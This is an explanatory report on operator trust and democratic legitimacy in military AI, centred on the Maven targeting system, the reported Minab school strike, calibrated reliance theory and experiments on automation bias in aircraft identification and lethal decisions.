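# Military AI: Operator Trust and Democratic Legitimacy

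## Operators, citizens and the meaning of trust

Trust in military artificial intelligence (AI) can mean two things, and a system may meet the standard for one without meeting the standard for the other. The first is operators' trust in the system's performance. Operators are the soldiers, analysts and commanders who use an AI system's output or supervise its actions, and their standard is calibrated reliance, which means following the system when it is likely to be right and overriding it when it is not. The second is the trust of a democracy's citizens, which concerns the authority to use the system. Their standard is democratic legitimacy, which a use of power has when citizens and their representatives authorise it, receive an explanation of it, oversee it and can correct it.

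Both standards apply to the Maven Smart System, the targeting software that US forces used in the war against Iran that began on February 28, 2026.

### The Maven Smart System

Maven came out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017, when American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Palantir, a US data-analytics company, builds the current system. It puts drone video, satellite images, radar and other intelligence on a single map, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

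Computer-vision models scan images and draw a yellow box around each potential target. Analysts are responsible for checking the labels. A user then selects a target and compares the time to strike, distance and fuel for the aircraft or other weapons that could reach it. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the effect, all on the same screen. A large language model helps planners search documents and sort and rank targets. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference that staff used to do this work in eight or nine separate systems, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

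With Maven's help, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which CSIS puts at ten times what was possible before the system existed. Stanley later gave a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

Another widely repeated figure is older and comes from training. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises that ended with live fire at practice targets. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, reported that the corps, using about 20 people, had matched the performance of the American targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 people finding targets and assigning them to firing units. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, each a choice to strike a target or dismiss it. Split equally among 20 people, that would leave each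 person 72 seconds per decision.

These figures measure output but not the share of targets that staff identified correctly. CSIS judges that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but it gives no error rate from the war. The first day's total also does not show how long anyone spent on a given target, because the administration had been planning the attack for weeks.

### What each party needs to know

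An operator looking at a yellow box needs to know how often such boxes are right in similar conditions. In 2024 Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) takes these figures from Pentagon data published by Bloomberg. They are two years old, so they are weak evidence about the models in use now. But they show why an average is a poor guide for an operator, who works in one kind of weather at a time. Probasco found that soldiers in the Army exercises noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather shifted and worked with the developers to improve it.

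The age of the data matters as much as the quality of the detection. On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from 156 to about 175, most of them children. A preliminary US military inquiry held American forces responsible, according to press reports. The school building had once been part of a military base, and American intelligence maps did not show the change. According to further press reports cited in a letter about the strike from Senator Schiff's office (2026), someone had entered a remark about a school in an intelligence tool that was not connected to the database planners use to develop targets. The reports also said that people had ignored warnings in the system that the intelligence was out of date.

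Accounts differ on what part AI played. Officials told the New York Times that human error was the likelier cause, and the sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed. Reviewers who had old information and did not compare new satellite photographs with earlier ones would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) lists over-reliance on AI among the reported causes, along with outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. The lesson for operators is much the same on either account. Software can outline a building perfectly while the record attached to it is years out of date, and only someone with the time and means to check will find out. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators have for such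 checks is "exceedingly small".

Citizens could do little with a table of detection rates by weather, and after Minab their representatives asked instead about the decisions behind the strike. Common Dreams reported that House Democrats wanted to know whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it. In a letter that Senator Gallego's office published, senators asked what the intended target had been and what level of command had authorised the strike.

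They have had few answers. In late November 2026, nearly nine months after the strike, the Pentagon had still not released its findings. In an October letter published by Representative Crow's office (2026), lawmakers complained that the department had not acknowledged responsibility either. They added that Central Command's staff for preventing and investigating civilian harm had reportedly shrunk from more than ten people to one. The number of US strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven's algorithms aided also remains classified, according to Shabibi (2026) in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the casualty-monitoring group Airwars.

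There is good reason for some of this secrecy, because an enemy who knew when the detection models fail could exploit those failures. But legislators and inspectors can examine secret material on the public's behalf, and they need the military to explain its decisions more than its software.

So the operator wants to know whether the system will perform as expected here and now, while the citizen wants to know who allowed it, under what limits, and who answers for it. A good answer to one question does not answer the other. Even if the system had a perfect detection record, citizens would not know from it who had approved the target list. Nor would an analyst know whether the object boxed on the screen is a missile launcher or a lorry just because Congress had voted unanimously for the system.

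### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, one party's willingness to depend on another party, or on a system, for a particular task. A full description of trust therefore includes who trusts, whom or what they trust, and for what. "Soldiers trust Maven" leaves out the task. An analyst could sensibly trust Maven to find vehicles on open ground in clear weather but refuse to trust it to tell whether a former barracks is still a barracks.

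Citizens also differ from operators in what they trust. Hardly any of them have seen the software, so when they say they trust the military with AI, they are mostly trusting people and institutions: the commanders who set the rules, the officials who buy the system, and the legislators who are supposed to oversee both. The task they have in mind is the use of force within limits, and recognising objects is a small part of that.

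A system or institution is trustworthy if depending on it is justified, whether or not anyone trusts it. Surveys can measure trust, but finding out whether a targeting system is trustworthy requires testing it on the task in question, and finding out whether a ministry is trustworthy requires looking at how it behaves when things go wrong. People can trust something that doesn't deserve it, or distrust something that does. For the same reason, public acceptance, meaning what people tell pollsters they approve of, is evidence about legitimacy but not the same thing.

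The distinction matters when interpreting the growth in Maven's use. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said at the conference Harper covered that the system had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. "Everybody wants this", he added. His remarks are decent evidence of demand, though he has an interest in the programme. They are weaker evidence of trust, since soldiers use the software their command gives them whether they like it or not, and they are no evidence that the system is trustworthy.

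Researchers who study soldiers usually mean trust in the operator's sense. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), an experiment with senior US officers, defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one perceives that it will reliably perform as expected. Lushenko distinguishes this from "perceptions of legitimacy or rightful conduct", which may matter more for trust in politics or the courts. He also concedes that trust in this sense may amount to over-reliance. International oversight of an AI system made the officers trust it more, so they did not wholly separate reliability from legitimacy.

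### Basic terms

A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions, which a person then accepts or rejects. Probasco puts Maven in this class. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Jon Lindsay, a scholar of military technology and former naval intelligence officer whose article Georgia Tech (2026) republished, observes that autonomous weapons get most of the public debate, while decision support is now central to most modern militaries. Some older weapons are also highly autonomous. The US Patriot air-defence system, for example, has long had a fully automatic mode.

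A human in the loop must approve each action, while a human on the loop watches the system act and can intervene. As CSIS describes it, Maven has a human in the loop, because a user selects the target and orders the strike. Some writers use the labels differently. Lushenko, for instance, says "on the loop" where humans supervise an algorithm's recommendations, and adds "off the loop" for systems that run without human oversight.

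None of these labels describes how much the human contributes. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London research institute, worries that approving targets could become "a mere formality" (quoted in Klare). Lindsay thinks the opposite danger is that people exaggerate the machine's role and overlook the human's, since AI supplies predictions and humans still have to judge what to do with them. Figures on how often operators in the Iran war rejected a recommendation, and whether they were right to, would help to decide between these views. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war.

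Operators can trust an automated system too much or too little. Automation bias is relying on a system more than its accuracy warrants. It includes acting on bad advice and failing to act because the system raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a system's advice when its accuracy warrants following it.

Aversion to automation can also cause deaths. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, with 290 people aboard. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own wrong judgment. Lindsay mentions the same shootdown in a passage about automation bias. To determine which error a crew made, investigators need a record of what the system displayed and how the crew responded, not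 just the death toll.

### Four combinations

Since operators and citizens ask different questions, their answers can combine in four ways. All the examples in the table are invented.

| | Legitimate to the public | Not legitimate to the public |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusted by operators** | A navy crew relies on mine-detection software that has found nearly every practice mine. Parliament approved its use and receives a yearly report on its errors. | Analysts rely on a target-ranking program that has served them well. The ministry bought it under a secret contract, and no legislator knows that it exists. |
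| **Not trusted by operators** | After open hearings, a legislature pays for an air-defence aid and publishes limits on its use. Crews saw it mistake birds for drones in training, and they ignore its alerts. | A ministry rushes a strike-planning tool into service without telling the legislature. Officers discover that its maps are four years old and stop opening it. |

The rows record how operators feel about a system, which may not match how it performs. The navy crew could be right about practice mines but badly wrong about a new type of mine in murky water. The air-defence crews may have seen an early version whose faults the developers have since fixed. If so, their distrust now makes them miss warnings they need.

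Maven does not fit neatly into one cell. Demand for it suggests that many operators trust it for at least some tasks. Congress can refuse the Pentagon's budget requests for Maven, so elected representatives have some say over whether the system exists, but they have much less say over how the military uses it. Members of Congress are still waiting to learn whether Maven had any part in choosing the school at Minab as a target.

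## When an operator relies on a system the right amount

The theory of calibrated reliance grew out of research on autopilots, ship navigation and factory controls, and later writers applied it to weapons. Much of its vocabulary dates from 1997, when Parasuraman and Riley, who studied how people work with machines, distinguished the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

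Use here means an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which leads people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting it or using it too little. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a task without due regard for how well people will perform afterwards, so that the operator's job becomes whatever the machine doesn't do.

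An invented air base can illustrate use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Its radar software labels each object it detects as a drone or a bird. A crew that turns the labels on for the night shift is using the software. After a week without a labeling mistake, the crew stops checking the labels against the camera picture, which is misuse, and a drone labeled "bird" gets through. A second crew has heard so many false alarms about gulls that it mutes the speaker, which is disuse. Headquarters then cuts each crew from three people to one, reasoning that the software does the classifying, and leaves that person to watch a quiet screen for eight hours. This is abuse, which Parasuraman and Riley warn can cause both misuse and disuse.

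Misuse corresponds closely to automation bias, and disuse to algorithm aversion. False alarms are a common cause of disuse. They often arise because designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the thing it detects is, and in air defence real targets are very rare.

The idea of abuse shifts some of the responsibility from the operator to the organisation. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reached a similar view by comparing two American air-defence systems. The Army's arrangements for Patriot favoured the machine's judgement, while the Navy's for Aegis favoured the human's. Doctrine, training and certification can all create such a bias before an operator ever uses the system.

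### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, explain what makes an operator's trust appropriate. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. An operator's beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and circumstances determine whether the operator acts on that intention. For example, an operator may trust an aid but not have time to switch it on.

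Lee and See describe three ways in which trust can match or fail to match what a system can do.

- **Calibration** is the match between the level of trust and the system's capability. A gunner who thinks a target-recognition aid is right nine times in ten, when it is right six times in ten, trusts it too much.
- **Resolution** is how finely trust separates different levels of capability. An analyst who calls two detection models "pretty good", when one is right 95 percent of the time and the other 55 percent, has poor resolution.
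- **Specificity** is how closely trust follows a particular part of the system (functional specificity) or a particular moment (temporal specificity). A planner with high functional specificity might trust Maven to detect vehicles but not to rank targets. The soldiers in the Army's Maven exercises who noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather shifted showed high temporal specificity.

Lee and See's example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* shows what can happen when temporal specificity is low. The ship's automated navigation malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground.

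People who tend to trust automation can still monitor it well. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4 percent of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7 percent. This may be because trusting people are better at adjusting their trust to the system they are using, though Lee and See say this explanation needs more research.

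### The decision rule

An operator has to choose between their own judgment and the system's only when the two disagree. The basic rule is then to follow the system if it is more likely to be right than the operator, given everything the operator can see. That includes the system's output, the operator's own reading of the sensor, the weather, and the age of the data.

The rule needs adjusting when one kind of error is worse than the other. Suppose that the system labels a contact as hostile and the operator thinks it is friendly. Let *p* be the chance that the system is right, *M* the cost of leaving a hostile aircraft alone, and *F* the cost of shooting down a friendly one. Overriding the system has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, and following it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*. The operator should therefore follow the system when

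*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5 and the basic rule applies unchanged. If shooting down a friendly aircraft is nine times as bad as the other error, the threshold rises to 0.9. If the system instead labels the aircraft "friendly" and the operator suspects an enemy, the same weighting means the operator should follow the system whenever its chance of being right is above 0.1. An operator should therefore require much stronger evidence to follow a system's advice to fire than its advice to hold fire.

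For example, an operator might apply the rule to 100 contacts in a setting where all errors are equally serious. Eighty contacts are clear and 20 are cluttered, meaning that buildings, terrain or birds make the picture harder to read.

| Policy | Clear contacts right (of 80) | Cluttered contacts right (of 20) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never follow the system | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Always follow the system | 78 | 12 | 90 |
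| Follow it only on clear contacts | 78 | 16 | 94 |

The system is right 97.5 percent of the time on clear contacts but only 60 percent on cluttered ones, while the operator is right 80 percent of the time on both. An operator who knows only that the system averages 90 percent will always follow it and make ten errors out of 100 contacts. One who also knows about the clutter will use their own judgment on cluttered contacts and make six. The operator therefore needs to know where the system fails, as well as its average accuracy, and to recognise those conditions on the screen.

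An operator also has to follow the system on the right contacts, not just the right number of them. The best policy in the table follows it on 80 contacts. An operator who followed it on 80 contacts picked at random would get 88 right on average, which is worse than the system working alone.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turns this logic into a method for analysing experiments. Its baseline is the score from always following the system or never following it, whichever is higher. In the example, that is 90. Its benchmark is the score of a perfectly rational person who uses all the available information to choose between the human's answer and the machine's. If clutter is the only useful clue, the benchmark is 94, so choosing well can add at most four correct answers.

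They then divide any shortfall from the benchmark into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the system too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. The operator who always follows the system has only reliance loss, while most of the random picker's shortfall is discrimination loss.

Guo and colleagues devised the method because the usual definition of appropriate reliance, accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, had led researchers to contradictory conclusions. In many experiments, people with an AI adviser do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they follow it too little, but most of their lost points come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they follow it too much. Discrimination loss can explain both findings, because people may override good advice in some cases and accept bad advice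 in others. The usual definition also relies on hindsight, whereas an operator with a contact on the screen can only judge how likely the system is to be right.

The two losses may need different remedies. Publishing a system's accuracy in tests helps people who misjudge how reliable it is overall. People who know its average accuracy but ignore the details of the case may need a better display, or a procedure that makes them commit to their own answer before they see the system's.

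### Learning where a system fails

The operator in the worked example has the great advantage of knowing that clutter is the problem. Experiments with civilians suggest that people are slow to discover such patterns themselves.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used one simulated AI system to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. The system's accuracy differed by task, but participants carried their beliefs about it from one task to the next. Someone whose estimate of its accuracy was ten points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate three to four points higher. Within a task, participants revised their estimates in the right direction, but at about half the rate that the evidence justified under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability.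 Some carry-over is reasonable when a person knows little about the new task, but it could mislead operators of a system like Maven, which offers image detection and a language model on the same screen.

Practice alone may not help either. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, asked 418 people in the United Kingdom to judge an AI system's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Participants' trust did not become better calibrated as they worked through the cases. They had little to learn from, because there were only 15 cases and the researchers did not reveal the true diagnoses. Military analysts can face the same difficulty, since they may find out only much later, if ever, whether they were right about a building they marked.

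### How higher accuracy can increase automation bias

Checking a system takes effort, and the more accurate the system is, the more often a check finds no error. Parasuraman and Riley list reliability and consistency among the factors that affect how well people monitor automation. Improving the software can therefore make its operators less careful.

A team can let more errors through after its system becomes more accurate, which is called the accuracy paradox. Suppose a system mislabels ten of every 100 contacts. The crew checks every label and catches six of the mistakes, so four get through. An upgrade then halves the system's errors to five. The crew is impressed and stops checking, so all five get through.

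Reduced checking is automation bias only if the stakes and the system's remaining error rate still justify the checks. If a system errs twice in 100 cases and a check catches half of its errors, people have to make 100 checks to prevent one mistake. Those checks would waste time if the mistake were a missorted parcel, but they would be worth making if it were an attack on the wrong building.

Operators' reliance on a system also depends on how hard its answers are to check. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed the experimental literature and found automation bias even in people with only one task, whereas earlier researchers had mostly blamed multitasking. The bias typically appeared when people were diagnosing a problem and the machine's answer was complicated to verify. Few of the studies tested statistically whether errors were more common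 with automation than without it, so the evidence is only suggestive. The pattern fits targeting decisions like the one at Minab, where the signs of a school were reportedly scattered across separate sources. To counter the bias, Lyell and Coiera suggest reducing the mental load on the user.

Two medical experiments show the behaviour behind the paradox. In a 2019 study of electronic prescribing, Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi found that people checked prescriptions less when they had software to help them. When the software was wrong, those who checked less made more errors.

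The other experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues, gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but their figure still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. Because all the readers saw ten correct suggestions first, the experiment can't show how much those suggestions contributed to the drop. A direct test would vary the system's early accuracy and compare how often people caught the same later errors.

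### Measuring trust and reliance

Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, developed one called the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST). Four of its nine statements concern understanding, such as "I understand the system's limitations," and five concern performance, such as "I am rarely surprised by how the system responds." Scores run from 1 to 7. A person can score highly on understanding and still be mistaken about the system's limitations.

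Porter and Fealing (2022), in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, tested whether TOAST scores predict what people do. They recruited 294 people online to sort pictures of full cartridges from pictures of empty casings. Participants could sort the pictures themselves or leave the task to a program called Helper, which was right 90 percent of the time for some participants and 60 percent for others. After a series of single decisions, they chose whether they or Helper would sort each block of four pictures, with a penalty for errors that ranged from 1 to 100 points. On average, 56 percent chose to sort the pictures themselves at the lowest penalty, and between 66 and 69 percent did so at the highest penalties.

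During the single decisions, questionnaire scores fell among people with the poor Helper and held steady among those with the good one. But the final scores did not correlate with how strongly a person's choices responded to the penalties (*r* = −0.03). The participants earned a dollar or two and saw the penalties in random order, so the result may not apply to soldiers, but it is still a reason not to use a questionnaire to predict behaviour. Porter and Fealing note that people may rely on a system they don't trust because they are bored or the task is too strenuous to do alone.

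Military researchers have struggled to write a better questionnaire. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, which included war games, virtual missions and live firing with armed drones and four-legged robots. They asked soldiers to choose between AI and a "battle buddy" for jobs such as providing covering fire or avoiding fratricide (killing one's own side by mistake). When they analysed which answers went together, the answers to one group of positively worded questions about trust ran in the opposite direction to the one expected. They concluded that this version "may not be a clear measure of trust", perhaps because some questions were confusing.

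The other approach is to count how often people accept the system's advice. This avoids the problem of self-report, but it measures only how much people rely on the system. In the worked example, the same acceptance rate could produce 94 correct answers or 88. To judge whether reliance is calibrated, researchers need to know, for each case, what the system recommended, what the operator would have decided alone, what the operator did and what the right answer was.

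Benk and Sokol (2026) object in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers define trust and reliance as different things but measure them in largely the same way. Studies have used the number of times a person follows an AI's predictions as evidence of both. With a single measure, researchers cannot detect when a person relied on a system without trusting it, or trusted it but had no time to use it. The objection is sound, and the remedy is to record attitude and behaviour separately, as Porter and Fealing did. People may still find the attitudes themselves hard to separate. Ventura and colleagues asked participants to rate trust, trustworthiness and accuracy on every case, and the participants could hardly tell the three apart.

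Benk and Sokol also argue that calibration makes sense only for well-defined problems with a knowable right answer. They criticize Guo and colleagues in particular, whose method assumes that everyone knows the options and what each outcome is worth. Telling a drone from a bird is a problem of this type, but deciding whether to strike a command post beside a clinic is much less so, because the answer depends on the commander's goal, the other ways to achieve it and how much risk to patients is acceptable. Even if a program estimates the blast radius well and an operator relies on that estimate to the right degree, that does not settle whether to strike.

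### Trust in equipment and trust in comrades

Under calibrated reliance, trust is a forecast of how a system will perform. Roff and Danks (2018) argue in *Trust but Verify* that such a forecast suits ordinary equipment but will not be enough for a truly autonomous weapon. They distinguish trust based only on a partner's predictability from a deeper trust based on understanding the partner's values, beliefs and dispositions. They call these "thin" and "thick" trust in the slides for a talk, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*.

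Thin trust is knowing what a partner will do in familiar conditions. *A Value-based Trust Assessment Model for Multi-agent Systems* (2019) repeats an earlier example of a driver who trusts a car to start in the morning without knowing how it works. Thick trust is knowing why a partner acts, which makes it possible to predict how they will act in situations new to both. Soldiers need only thin trust in a vehicle, but they need thick trust in one another because battles change quickly and training cannot cover every case.

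On this account, soldiers can have neither thin nor thick trust in an autonomous weapon. A weapon that responds to new contexts and makes its own plans will not be predictable enough in war for thin trust. Soldiers also cannot have thick trust in it, because they do not know its reasons, and human ideas of belief and desire may not apply to it. More autonomy therefore means less trust, at least for the near-future weapons Roff and Danks had in mind. They propose three changes that might help: giving each weapon a specialist handler, as military dogs have; training it with the whole unit; and reforming development and procurement so that everyone involved understands it.

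The claim about predictability may be too strong. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, points out that the law of war requires combatants to be able to control a weapon's effects. Any weapon that is lawful to use must therefore be predictable enough for some thin trust.

It is less clear that thick trust in a machine makes sense. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) describes the objection that people can rely on technology but cannot trust it, because moral considerations do not influence what a machine does. It replies that trust in technology has two objects, the technology and its supplier. RUSI, a London defence institute, likewise defines trust in AI as a set of expectations about its behaviour, without reference to intention or morality in the machine. In these terms, an operator who believes that a weapon "respects" civilians holds two beliefs. One is that the weapon will hold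 fire when civilians are near, which testers can check. The other is that the people who designed it and set its limits cared whether it did.

Wood gives moral trust a larger role. Following the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, he separates performance trust, which concerns whether a partner is capable and reliable, from moral trust, which concerns whether it is ethical and sincere. A targeting system could hit enemy vehicles dependably while taking no account of the civilians around them. Wood would call a second system more ethical if its designers made it hold back when civilians were at risk, even though this made it strike less dependably. But he admits that "ethical" is an awkward word for a machine, and his evidence for it would be a record of restraint across many tests, which is still thin trust, based on restraint instead of accuracy.

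Even if thick trust requires reasons, Wood doubts that software that explains its outputs would be enough to produce it. An explanation is useful only to someone who already trusts it, and a misleading one may damage trust more than no explanation would. Soldiers also trust one another without seeing into one another's minds, so he considers familiarity as a source of trust and develops the comparison with dog handlers. An experienced handler cannot say exactly why a dog behaves as it does, but senses when it is about to misbehave. Pilots and tank commanders describe a similar feel for their machines.

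The comparison shows how people can work safely with a partner they don't fully understand, and it keeps responsibility with the handler. But it is limited as a guide to calibrated reliance. Wood concedes that familiarity may produce trust without accurate predictions, and that handlers also need some technical knowledge. A software update can also change a weapon's behaviour overnight, while a dog's character changes slowly. After each update, the handler would have to test the weapon again before relying on a feel for it gained from the old version.

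## Experiments on automation bias in military settings

Critics of military AI often warn that officers will approve whatever a targeting system recommends. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) objects that legal and ethical scholars tend to assume this without evidence, and that they overlook research in which people facing risky decisions were reluctant to rely on machines.

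Five studies provide some evidence from military tasks, and their results seem to conflict. In one, people deferred to a robot adviser more than half the time when it disagreed with them, although its advice was random. In another, trainee officers seemed to ignore an AI system's labels altogether.

### Identifying aircraft

The largest study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's, which they could tell from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds. The aircraft was partly covered in the five easier test rounds, and in the five harder ones a feature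 could be completely hidden.

After each answer, an adviser usually offered its own identification, and participants could keep their answer or switch. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training. They also randomized whether the advice was correct. Participants' initial answers show what each person would have decided alone.

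Reliance on the AI depended on how much people knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. People at the bottom of the index had a 20 percent chance of switching their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 percent for people with a modest background in AI and fell to 16 percent for those at the top. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are the most overconfident about it. In their view, complete newcomers are wary of AI, people with some exposure trust it too much, and people with a lot of exposure know its limits.

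These percentages understate how much participants deferred to the adviser. Participants switched answers in 23 percent of all rounds with advice, but random advice contradicts a first answer only about half the time. If almost nobody switched when the adviser agreed with them, participants switched in nearly half of the disagreements.

Switching is also not the same as automation bias, since it can correct a mistake as well as create one. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing, and someone who can barely tell the aircraft apart has good reason to listen to an adviser that might do better. Participants with a perfect practice score relied on the AI less, switching 18 percent of the time after its advice, compared with over 25 percent for those who got every practice round wrong. The best performers also switched more often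 for a well-tested AI than for one still in testing (20 against 16 percent), while the weakest treated the two alike.

Another of their results is better evidence that knowledge of AI improves judgment. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of AI-prompted switches that corrected a mistake rose from about half to nearly 70 percent as background in AI increased. But three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on the 0-to-1 index of AI background, and only 25 answered both knowledge questions correctly. The survey took place in 2022, before chatbots such as ChatGPT were in wide use, so "experience with AI" mostly meant experience with translation apps, film recommendations, and the like.

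Horowitz and Kahn surveyed the public partly because they saw no reason to think that military personnel would perform this task differently. Kahn and colleagues later gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and found that the cadets performed it differently from the public.

The cadets took part in May 2025. They were volunteers from a compulsory international relations course, where 529 had been invited. Kahn and colleagues compared them with the 702 people from the 2022 survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. They then looked at the easier rounds with an AI adviser, because participants in those rounds could check the advice against the picture.

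| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of easier rounds with wrong AI advice (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |

The 3.9 and 8.3 percent figures both measure how often cadets followed bad AI advice, but with different denominators. The 3.9 percent figure is a share of all easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong. The 8.3 percent figure comes from a statistical model of the rounds in which the advice was wrong. There were about half as many of those, so the rate roughly doubles. On either measure, cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the public.

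The model also adjusts for age, sex, attitudes to AI, background in AI and practice scores. Adjusting for practice scores matters because the cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 percent. The difference between the groups remained after the adjustment, so skill at recognising aircraft probably doesn't explain all of it.

Cadets also paid more attention to how well the adviser had been tested. They switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 percent when it was still in testing, but whether it was human or AI made little difference to them. The young civilians switched at almost the same rate however the adviser was described. A person who knows only how much testing a system has had should rely more on a well-tested system, as the cadets did.

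Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) credits training with the difference between the cadets and the comparison group. Kahn and colleagues think training probably helped but say they cannot prove it. Cadets were not randomly assigned to receive AI training. They had also chosen a military career and won places at a selective academy, while the comparison group came from nine countries.

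The three-year gap between the surveys also complicates the comparison. Kahn and colleagues argue that the task does not depend on technical knowledge and that the average person's understanding of AI had changed little by 2025. Yet they accept that the cadets' stronger background in AI partly reflects the spread of AI tools since 2022. In their model, background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. This makes it less likely that greater exposure to AI explains the cadets' advantage, but it also casts some doubt on the idea that lessons about AI produced it. A direct test would be to teach half of a class about automation bias and give the whole class the aircraft task before and after.

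The figures for rejecting correct advice are much weaker evidence. The AI was right in only about half of the rounds, so a rate of 44 or 45 percent of all rounds implies that people rejected correct advice almost nine times in ten. This is probably a result of how Kahn and colleagues coded the responses. They counted people as following advice only if they switched their answer to match it. They say they analyzed only advice that contradicted a person's first answer, but the paper has 1,592 rounds, about as many as one would expect without that restriction. With 702 people, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, the expected total is about 1,560. The paper therefore seems to count people as averse to the algorithm even when they were right from the start and kept their answer after the AI agreed.

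Even when the AI disagreed, participants who kept their answers may have been confident in themselves rather than distrustful of the machine, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. Their data therefore cannot establish that the cadets were as averse to algorithms as the public, or that aversion was more common than automation bias.

### Deciding whether to use force

A wrong answer in the aircraft task had no stated victims. Three other research teams asked participants to decide whether to kill someone.

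In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) deliberately made people unsure of their own judgment. In their first experiment, 135 people played an armed drone operator for 12 rounds. Each round began with eight greyscale pictures of possible destinations, shown for 0.65 seconds each. Half of the pictures were marked with a symbol for enemy fighters and half with a symbol for civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had.

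A humanlike robot, in the room or on a screen, then agreed or disagreed at random with each participant's answer. Participants answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. To make participants take the task seriously, Holbrook and colleagues had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification 58.3 percent of the time. In 61.9 percent of disagreements, their decision about the missile went against their own first identification. They almost never changed an identification the robot agreed with. Their first identifications were right in 72.1 percent of rounds, but after a disagreement their accuracy fell to 53.8 percent, little better than chance.

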